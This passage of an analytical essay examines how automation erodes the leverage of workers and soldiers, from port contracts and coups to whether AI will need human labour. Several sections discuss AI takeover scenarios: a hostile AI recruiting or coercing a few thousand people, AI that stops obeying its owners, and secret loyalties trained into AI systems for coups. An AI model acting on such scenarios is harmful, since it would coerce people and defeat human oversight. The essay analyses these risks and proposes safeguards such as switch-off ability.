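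The ban is also narrow, because the contract defines "fully automated" as "devoid of human interaction". Other clauses protect more jobs. Employers may not use remotely operated cranes to load and unload ships. They may add them in the yard, but must assign at least one operator to each crane whenever it serves ships and trucks at the same time, even though one worker can run several, as Journal of Commerce (2024) notes.

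The contract prohibits all automation and AI in clerical work. Clerks must visually check every truck that enters or leaves, in real time. Their place as humans in the loop depends on the threat of a strike and has little to do with edge cases.

Employers can still introduce other technology if the union objects, but they have to negotiate locally for up to 120 days, then take the dispute to a joint committee and finally to an arbitrator, whose decision is binding. An employer who breaks the rules can owe $10,000 a day, and the union may stop work if the employer refuses to acknowledge the violation. The contract therefore gives workers a say in staffing and slows automation without stopping it.

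Dockworkers on the Pacific coast hold much the same position in the supply chain but have accepted almost the opposite terms. The employers' group Pacific Maritime Association (2025) quotes their contract as allowing "no interference by the Union" with labour-saving devices. The eastern union claims that automation at Los Angeles and Long Beach has eliminated some 600 jobs. Unions can use the same leverage to win money, security or fixed staffing, but they have to choose among them.

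East coast employers argue that staffing rules could leave the union with less work in the long run. They have little spare land, so they can handle more cargo only by stacking containers more densely. USMX's *Port Modernization and Investment in Technology* (2024) describes a terminal that nearly doubled its volume after it installed modern cranes.

Higher pay also gives employers a stronger reason to automate. If all 45,000 dockworkers were at the top of the scale and worked 2,000 hours a year, a raise of $24 an hour would cost about $2.2 billion a year, and replacing them would save that much more each year. Employers cannot fully act on this incentive until 2030, but they can plan for automation before then.

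### Automation aimed at well-paid workers

American firms have often automated the jobs of people who earn more than comparable workers. Economists call the part of a wage above what the worker could earn elsewhere a rent. *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025) examines how automating these jobs affected wages and productivity between 1980 and 2016.

Employers have more reason to automate jobs that pay rents, meaning wages above what the worker could earn elsewhere. Suppose a worker earns $27 an hour but could earn only $20 in another job, and a machine can do the work for $25. By switching to the machine, the employer saves $2 an hour and the worker loses $7, so together they are $5 worse off. If the wage had been $20, the employer would have kept the worker, and the work would have cost the economy $20 an hour instead of $25.

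Acemoglu and Restrepo divided American workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, ethnicity and whether they were immigrants. They estimated the share of each group's tasks that machines had taken over, using data on robots, software and specialised machinery in 49 industries. Then they compared these estimates with wage changes in census data.

A group's average wage fell by about 19% relative to other groups for every additional 10 percentage points of its tasks that were automated. About 15 of those 19 points reflected weaker demand for the group's labour. This part was estimated from wages near the bottom of each group, which contain little or no rent (pay above what a worker could earn elsewhere). Wages higher up fell further, especially between the 70th and 95th percentiles, and this extra fall accounted for the other 4 points. It came from the loss of jobs that paid a rent. On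 average, the automated jobs had paid about 35% more than the displaced workers could earn elsewhere.

In total, automation explained 52% of the growth in wage inequality between groups, and lost rents explained about a fifth of that. The cost savings from automation raised productivity by 3% over the whole period, but moving people out of their best jobs cancelled 60% to 90% of the gain.

The estimates depend on strong assumptions, including that machines took over only routine tasks. Part of the pay in some well-paid jobs also compensates for unpleasant work. When Acemoglu and Restrepo corrected for job quality, one of their estimates of the rent fell from 37% to 28%, which is still large.

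Workers can earn a rent, meaning more than they could earn elsewhere, without having leverage. The rent can come from a union's bargaining power, but also from a licensing rule or from an employer who pays extra so that staff work harder. Dizikes (2026), in the MIT News article *Study*, describes firms as using automation to control certain workers' wages. The data do not establish that motive, because an employer who only compared the cost of a worker with the cost of a machine would make the same choices.

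Wages around the 99th percentile of each group fell no more than those at the bottom, probably because machines could not yet do some of the jobs with the highest rents. High pay gives employers a reason to replace workers, but they cannot do so until a machine can do the job, so the cap on wages set by compute did not yet apply to these workers.

### Soldiers who did not fire

Rulers depend on soldiers and police much as owners depend on workers, but the penalties for refusing orders are harsher. A soldier who disobeys may face prison or execution, and soldiers cannot openly form a union. Even so, such refusals have decided the outcome of many uprisings.

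In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns against governments and occupiers between 1900 and 2006. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. Campaigns were much more likely to succeed if members of the security forces changed sides or stopped obeying. These defections may not have caused all of the difference, because soldiers also abandon rulers who are already losing.

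Expectations matter even more in coups. Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that officers mainly want to avoid fighting each other and to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore try to seize broadcasting stations early to convince everyone that the coup has already succeeded. The coordination condition applies here even without a union, because each officer's willingness to refuse depends on a guess about what the others will do.

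On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched in Leipzig, in communist East Germany. The government had assembled roughly 8,000 police, soldiers and factory militiamen, and many people expected a massacre. Some militiamen failed to report for duty. Three local party officials joined the conductor Kurt Masur in a public appeal for calm. The party's acting chief in the city asked Berlin for instructions, did not get them in time, and told the police to hold back unless the crowd attacked them. Soviet troops stationed nearby stayed in their barracks. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. Nobody gave a final order to shoot, so this was not a simple mutiny, but the officials hesitated partly because they could not be sure what would happen if they gave the order.

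In August 1991, senior Soviet officials tried to take power from President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent thousands of troops and hundreds of tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, held out in the parliament building with a crowd around it. The plotters needed an elite KGB unit called Alpha to storm the building. Alpha's officers refused, several senior commanders stalled, and a few tank crews went over to Yeltsin. The coup collapsed after three days. Most of the soldiers in Moscow never had to decide whether to fire, because a few hundred specialists and their commanders had already prevented the assault.

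Refusing an order fails to stop it when the ruler can find someone else to carry it out. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, who commanded one of China's best armies, refused to lead it against the protesters in Beijing. The leadership removed him, other officers led the army into the city, and troops killed hundreds of people, possibly more, in early June.

### How many have to obey

Suppose a ruler has 100,000 soldiers and police, and 5,000 of them would willingly fire on a crowd. If the ruler needs 8,000 people, as in Leipzig, at least 3,000 of them must obey against their will. If machines let each person do the work of ten, the ruler needs only 800 and can choose them all from the willing 5,000. The opinions of the other 95,000 then matter much less. The ruler still has to work out who the willing ones are, which is hard when soldiers hide their doubts.

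A smaller force is also less likely to include someone who refuses. If an operation fails unless everyone obeys, and each person independently has a 99% chance of obeying, a force of 100 will carry it out 37% of the time and a force of ten 90% of the time. The ruler can also pay each of the ten much more and watch them more closely.

Each remaining soldier gains power as the group shrinks, but the group as a whole loses it. In the Shapley example, nine essential people got 0.1 each, or 0.9 between them, while one essential person would get 0.5.

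Relying on few people also endangers a ruler, because ten people can conspire more easily than 8,000. A ruler who relied on a small team of drone operators could lose power if they changed sides, much as the plotters of 1991 failed when Alpha refused to attack the parliament building. A ruler is safest when the job takes few people and several groups can do it. In October 1993 Yeltsin wanted to remove his opponents from the same building. Alpha again hesitated to attack, but Yeltsin also had tanks, and a handful of tank crews shelled the building until the defenders gave up.

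### When the substitute is a machine

None of these workers or soldiers faced a machine that could take over their whole job at once. Europe took decades to switch from coal to oil. The FAA replaced its controllers with other people, and McLure told Congress in 1986 that the first major labour-saving features of the agency's planned automated system would not arrive before the early 1990s. Port operators have machines that can do much of a dockworker's job, but rebuilding a terminal to use them takes years. In Leipzig and Moscow, only another soldier could replace one who refused.

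The cases are good evidence of how people in essential roles fare when replacing them means finding and training other people. But no owner in these cases could copy software to every site overnight, and no ruler had robots in reserve before the first soldier refused, so they cannot show whether workers and soldiers would keep any leverage against such technology.

In August 1983, about 675,000 employees of the Bell System, which ran most of the American telephone network, went on strike for three weeks. Automatic exchanges had long connected most calls, so people could still dial their neighbours. Callers who needed an operator had to wait, and repairs and new installations piled up. The strikers had some leverage because this work still needed people, but it grew only as fast as the equipment broke down.

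## How much leverage a small human workforce would keep

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI models, asks what would happen to AI if a plague killed everyone. Today, the power stations would soon fail and the computers would stop. If AI were self-sufficient, robots would maintain the power stations, mine the raw materials, make the chips and build more robots, so the number of AI systems could keep growing. Until AI is self-sufficient, it needs people to keep working, and those people might be able to demand something in return.

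In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagreed by decades about how long AI will need humans. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI will more likely than not exist within 10 years, and had written in January 2026 that it might take only five. Lee, who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, puts the chance at under 10% within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

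### Hands, repairs and chip plants

Lee doubts that robots' bodies are good enough. A human hand has many touch sensors and moves precisely, and he thinks no humanoid on sale comes close. Cotra thinks software limits robots more than hardware does, and Binder (2026) agrees in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. People have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and amputees farm and weld with split hooks that have no sense of touch, so a crude hand can do skilled work if it is controlled well. Language models' rapid progress in robot tests in late 2026 also supports Cotra's view.

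Lee's argument about repairs is stronger. A human body can work for decades, but a robot may have to go back to the factory after a week because a motor in its elbow has worn out. Suppose an AI economy runs 10 million robots and each repair takes a person four hours. Repairs would occupy a million people full time if every robot broke down once a week, but about 19,000 if every robot broke down once a year. Robots might eventually repair each other, but until then, the number of people they need could depend as much on their reliability as on their intelligence.

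Making enough robots will also take time. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to 100 million or more cheap, repairable robots. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. The supply of precision reducers, gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb, would currently limit production to about 500,000 a year. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think production could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million a year by the end of 2030. If output stayed at 10 million a year and each robot lasted five years, the world would never have more than 50 million. But output could keep rising after 2030, especially if robots helped build the factories.

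Chip plants also depend on knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings keep a particular machine working. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because demand for AI chips makes it so valuable. AI might also become general enough to study the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee suspects that the plants have already automated most routine tasks and still need people because machines sometimes break. If so, the specialists mostly handle exceptions.

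The blogger dnhkng argues in *The Silicon Leash* that AI cannot design its way around this dependence, because chip plants cost $20 billion to $40 billion each and rely on tacit knowledge and a single supplier of advanced lithography machines. dnhkng concludes that neither people nor AI could safely turn on the other. But closing the plants would limit AI's growth long before it threatened AI's survival, because installed chips would keep working for years, whereas a power cut would stop them immediately. This leverage would also belong to a few companies and their staff, whose interests may differ from everyone else's.

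### Thousands or tens of millions

Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over most of the remaining physical work. She points out that engineers automated arithmetic and chess with specialised programs, but broad training produced coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time. Lee expects cheaper, specialised machines to do 95% to 99% of a job while a person brings them parts, repairs them or unloads the truck. He would therefore think he was wrong if the number of humanoids rose rapidly. If robotics advanced quickly but companies bought few humanoids, he would conclude that people still had an essential role.

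Cotra wants researchers to map everything involved in producing and powering AI, count the people it needs and track how that number changes. She guesses that it needs tens of millions of people today, and thinks a future AI population could be sustained by millions of robots and only thousands of people. Lee thinks it would take far more people, perhaps tens of millions, because the last 1% of the work is spread across so many places. For example, if a mine in Chile occasionally needs a person, that person has to be in Chile.

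Having people on site at all times can take far more workers than the work itself requires. If 100,000 mines, substations and other sites each needed ten minutes of human work a day, that work would occupy about 2,900 people full time. Keeping somebody at every site day and night would take about 420,000. Owners could reduce the larger number by installing spare machines, so that a site could keep running until a travelling technician arrived.

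Cotra cares about the number mainly because of the risk that AI takes over. If AI needed only a few thousand people, it might be able to recruit or coerce enough of them. Suppose one person in 10,000 would willingly work for a hostile AI. That is about 800,000 people worldwide, more than enough if the AI needs 5,000 workers and far too few if it needs 20 million.

The workers' leverage also depends on how many people could do the work. In the Shapley calculation used earlier for an owner and nine workers, the workers' combined share is k/(n + 1) if they bargain separately and production needs k of the n people who could do the job.

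| Workers needed | People able to do the work | Workers' combined share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 6,000 | 83% |
| 20 million | 1 billion | 2% |
| 5,000 | 1 billion | 0.0005% |

A few thousand specialists whom almost no one else could replace would have far more leverage than 20 million labourers whom a billion others could replace. The labourers could gain much more leverage by bargaining together, but only if most of the billion potential replacements joined them. Cotra's headcount would therefore be more informative if it included how long it would take to replace each person.

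Another measure, from Cotra's newsletter Planned Obsolescence, is the share of output that would disappear if people left. In every major sector it is still 100%, since even the most mechanised farms would produce nothing without people. A sector reaches "adequacy" when machines can produce anything on their own, "parity" when removing the AI would reduce output more than removing the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would increase output. Cotra expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later and supremacy within a further year. The mines, factories and power stations that supply AI would follow.

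When machines are barely adequate, a strike could still be disastrous for owners, but it would no longer stop everything. Workers and owners might not know that machines had become adequate. As Cotra notes, nobody would hand research over to AI that could barely do it, so a strike might be the first real test of whether machines could manage without the workers.

### Workers directed by AI

AI may replace people's expertise long before it can replace their physical work. Cotra asked Lee to imagine an AI population sustained by a thousand unskilled people with cameras on their heads and earpieces telling them what to do. Lee thinks a society like this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people can. But he thinks it would need tens of millions of workers rather than a thousand, and he hopes they would refuse to live that way.

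AI-directed labour is also the first phase of the "industrial explosion" that Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation, described in 2025. They argued that AI could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years by directing human workers. In the second phase, robot factories that build more robot factories would take over. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and MacAskill, follows the same sequence and adds a final phase of atomically precise manufacturing, which would build things atom by atom.

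Workers in the first phase might be well paid. Binder expects factories could hire more people at the start of a boom, because companies would want to expand faster than they could build robots. Lee and Cotra's scenario differs from Davidson and Hadshar's mainly in who is in charge of the worker with an earpiece, which could be a company paying a good wage or an AI that had taken over.

Even if these workers were well paid, they would not have much leverage, because one of the four conditions for leverage is that workers are slow to replace. Unlike an air traffic controller, a person who only has to follow spoken instructions might be useful after an afternoon, and the AI would still know everything the previous worker had learned. The workers would also find it difficult to coordinate, since the AI could see and hear whatever they did on the job.

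Directed workers might also not understand what they were refusing. The officers of the KGB's Alpha unit knew in 1991 that the coup plotters wanted them to storm a parliament building, but a worker instructed through an earpiece to connect a blue cable to a grey box may have no idea what the box is for.

A small human workforce would still have some leverage. A worker might be the only person within reach of a remote mine, and anyone who can repair a machine can also sabotage it. If AI needed tens of millions of workers, it could not replace them all at once. But none of this leverage would come from expertise, so better training would do little to protect it.

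### The case that leverage fades

People could lose their influence even if no AI turned against them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments serve their citizens partly because of elections and partly because they need people to pay taxes, run offices and join the army. AI could take over much of this work and generate most of the tax revenue. Elections might continue, but a government would lose less by ignoring voters.

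Attempts to solve one part of this problem could worsen another, which Kulveit and colleagues call shifting the burden. For example, if the state supported everyone whom AI had put out of work, people would have an income but would depend on a state that no longer depended on their taxes. A loss of influence need not be permanent. *Gradual disempowerment* makes a claim about the long run, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses "permanent disempowerment" only for cases where people have lost both their influence and any realistic means of restoring it.

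In 2021 Ben Garfinkel made a similar argument about democracy in *Is Democracy a Fad?*. He drew on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that industrialisation made elites less afraid of democracy and more afraid of resisting it. Voters can divide up a landowner's estate more easily than a car factory, and industrial employers benefit from public schools. Elites also have more to fear from city crowds and soldiers in mass armies than from scattered farmers. Garfinkel expects automation to reverse these changes. Strikes and draft resistance would stop working, while a large class living on welfare might demand more redistribution.

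In *Tearing at the Seams?* (2026), Moritz von Knebel reviewed the research on why democracy spread and found better support for some explanations than for others. Many European countries extended the vote around major wars, when rulers needed willing soldiers. Employers' need for educated workers also seems to have helped. However, von Knebel found little correlation between democracy and how heavily armed citizens are, and concluded that fear of revolt was probably not the main cause. Gun ownership is a poor measure of that fear, since nonviolent campaigns have succeeded more often than violent ones. Still, the link with mass armies suggests that military automation could weaken democracy even in countries where nobody expects a revolution.

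Kulveit and colleagues, like Binder, compare an AI-funded government to a petrostate, whose rulers can ignore their people because their money comes from oil. *Position* (2026), which proposes taxing AI use, overstates the comparison by claiming that most citizens of countries such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Both states have spent heavily on their citizens while denying them political power. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions can survive a windfall if they are already strong. But Norway still needs its people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so its example doesn't show whether institutions would survive the more extreme case that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

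Davidson, Hadshar and Lukas Finnveden described a faster way to lose leverage in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). A head of state might have robotic soldiers and AI officials loyal to him personally. Somebody at an AI company could also train a secret loyalty into systems that the government later used. In either case, a few loyal technicians might be enough to carry out a coup.

### Leverage over AI and over its owners

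A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* points out that a new ruler who replaced disloyal soldiers with AI would have to trust the AI and could not easily use people to control it. The ruler would therefore depend on machines that might be disloyal too.

People who can pressure the owners of AI may not be able to pressure the AI itself, and the reverse is also possible. If AI obeys its owners, a technician who refuses to work is bargaining with a company or government, which can raise wages or change its plans. If AI stops obeying, the owners and the technician may be on the same side, and the technician's leverage depends on whether the AI can run without him or replace him.

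| Role | Leverage over owners | Leverage over AI that no longer obeys its owners |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-plant specialist | High while few others can do the job | Can halt its growth, but installed chips keep working |
| Power-station operator | High, though a strike also harms the public | High unless the AI controls another power source |
| Labourer directed by AI | Low unless most people refuse together | Low for the same reason |
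| Military robot technician | High if the ruler has no loyal substitute | Depends on how long the robots run without repairs |
| Voter or shareholder | Lasts as long as others enforce the law | Little unless the AI also respects the law |

Owners would choose who filled these roles and would presumably favour people who were loyal or easy to replace. A hostile AI would have the same incentive. Cotra thinks AI could take over the world and keep firm control while still needing people for important physical tasks. If it could reliably coerce a few thousand people, as slaveholders coerced the people they depended on, it might not need to bargain with them.

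Even a human workforce with real leverage over AI might not use that leverage for everyone's benefit. Chip specialists could demand higher pay for themselves and ignore the people AI had put out of work. Dockworkers and miners sometimes won gains that spread to others, but they lived among other workers and often needed their support. A few thousand highly paid specialists might have more in common with the owners than with other workers.

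### The case that leverage lasts or matters less

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that stories of gradual disempowerment show society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. People can organise against what they expect AI to do, and he thinks fear of advanced AI could cause major social conflict before the technology arrives. This is a good reason to doubt that people will lose power smoothly, but it does not show that the opposition would win. Opponents would have the best chance while AI still depended on many people, and might have little chance if they waited until their jobs had gone.

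A few unautomated tasks could also preserve workers' leverage for longer than forecasts of rapid growth suggest. Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because the people freed from the other 19 tasks could all help with the last one. He argues from this that such tasks would not prevent an industrial explosion. Workers could still have leverage, because production would stop if they all stopped doing the last task. They would lose that leverage once machines could do the task, which Binder expects to happen before production has grown 20-fold.

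Some people hope that AI or its owners would keep humans as a reserve for emergencies, because a solar storm or a software fault could disable many machines at once but people would not fail in the same way. This is reasonable for the near future, when people can still repair most equipment. But a capable AI might find it cheaper to keep spare machines in shielded buildings, and a human reserve might need only a tiny fraction of humanity. People who rarely practised would also lose the skills that made them useful, as Bainbridge warned. An owner who worried about rebellion would have to weigh that risk against the help independent people might give in a rare emergency.

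Law and ownership could protect people who do no essential work. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. It also discusses companies run by AI but owned by people, who would have a reason to stop the AI from spending money on its own goals. Retired people show that this kind of protection can work. They cannot strike, but they vote, own property and receive pensions. However, their position may depend on younger people who still work and expect to grow old themselves.

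In *AI &amp; Jobs*, Anton Leicht describes three views of what would happen to such protections after full automation. On the "thin veneer" view, welfare and democracy exist because people could otherwise strike or revolt, so they would end once people could no longer make that threat. The "deep utopia" view holds that people are willing to share once there is enough to go around. The company Mechanize supports this view by pointing to centuries of growth in welfare and charity. Leicht favours a "thick veneer", in which institutions and habits keep working for some time but slowly decay because nobody has the leverage to repair them.

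Leicht's main reason is that redistribution depends on people being able to imagine themselves in each other's place. Most people today work or have worked, and could lose a job. After full automation, the few owners might come to see everyone else as a burden. Leicht cites America's cuts to foreign aid as evidence that rich countries may withdraw even cheap and useful help from people who have no leverage. But foreign recipients cannot vote in American elections, so the cuts are weaker evidence of how a democracy would treat its own citizens.

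The growth of welfare is also weak evidence for a deep utopia, because workers had leverage throughout the period. Groups that lost their economic importance but kept the vote would provide better evidence. If their benefits lasted for decades, institutions would seem to be more than a veneer, but the thin veneer view would look more plausible if the benefits shrank as soon as these groups stopped being useful.

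Even if many people had jobs, they would not necessarily have leverage. In *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, Borretti imagines an economy in which people work as teachers, therapists, personal chefs and fitness instructors because customers want a human. He notes that nothing would happen if all the world's podcasters went on strike. He argues that a group has power only if it can coordinate and can threaten violence or the loss of essential work.

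Borretti considers the objection that rich countries have moved most workers into services without becoming dictatorships. He answers that the remaining drivers and dockworkers can still paralyse an economy, and that everyone else benefits from their power. He admits that this is hard to disprove, because it predicts little change until AI has replaced nearly all the essential workers. Comparing countries that have automated different shares of essential work might test it sooner, though richer countries also tend to automate more and have older democracies.

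### Keeping human roles on purpose

Kulveit and colleagues suggest preserving human roles by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, limiting what AI may own, and taxing AI revenue to pay for human participation in important sectors. They expect these measures to be mostly stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get around a rule the more money it costs them.

Leicht would encourage people to keep vital roles in work that AI is slow to master, and require a human in the loop only where that person improves the result. This approach should cost less than protecting every job, but it would protect fewer people each year as AI improved. Leicht therefore wants governments to use the time to build institutions that can work without mass employment. *Position* similarly recommends passing a tax on AI before governments lose their reasons to serve citizens.

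*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that if AI could run welfare programmes or the Federal Reserve better than people, keeping people in charge would mean accepting worse results. Companies and armies would face a similar trade-off under more pressure, because a rival that used AI could take their customers or defeat them.

The output a country loses by keeping human workers depends heavily on how fast its economy could grow without them. If a rule requiring human workers lowered annual growth from 3% to 2.5%, a rival without the rule would be 5% ahead after ten years. Binder estimates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about every year. If human roles stretched that doubling time from 12 months to 14, the rival would produce about 2.7 times as much after ten years. A government might accept a 5% gap for the sake of its citizens, but would find the larger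 gap much harder to accept if the rival were hostile.

An international agreement could reduce this pressure, but Binder doubts that it would last, since any country that allowed automation could become much richer within a few years. Davidson and MacAskill discuss why authoritarian states might have an advantage in an industrial explosion. One plausible reason is that they could ignore objections to rapid construction. Automation would also benefit their rulers by increasing production and reducing their dependence on people who might oppose them.

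A legal requirement to employ people gives workers little leverage if the machines can run without them. An owner could break the law during a strike, or a government could suspend it. To make people hard to bypass, engineers could build AI chips that stopped working unless several independent people regularly renewed a licence. Those people would have a great deal of power, so a ruler might bribe or threaten them. Giving courts, legislatures and rival parties the power to renew the licence would make this harder, but a disagreement among them would be more likely to shut down something essential.

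If machines replace soldiers, governments could require the machines to refuse unlawful orders, as some soldiers have done. This might prevent a coup without the need for a large human army. But whoever trained or updated the machines could remove the restriction, so independent inspectors would need access to the software, and no single official should be able to change it. The restriction would also do little against AI that had stopped obeying people altogether.

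Governments that automated most jobs could still preserve the ability to change course, for example by keeping elections, independent courts and a way to switch AI systems off. Switching AI off would be a credible threat only if society could function without it for a while. That would require people who knew how to run the electricity grid, the ports and the payment system without AI, and regularly practised doing so. Maintaining these skills would cost money every year, and they might never be needed, so a government competing with a faster-growing rival would be tempted to let them lapse.
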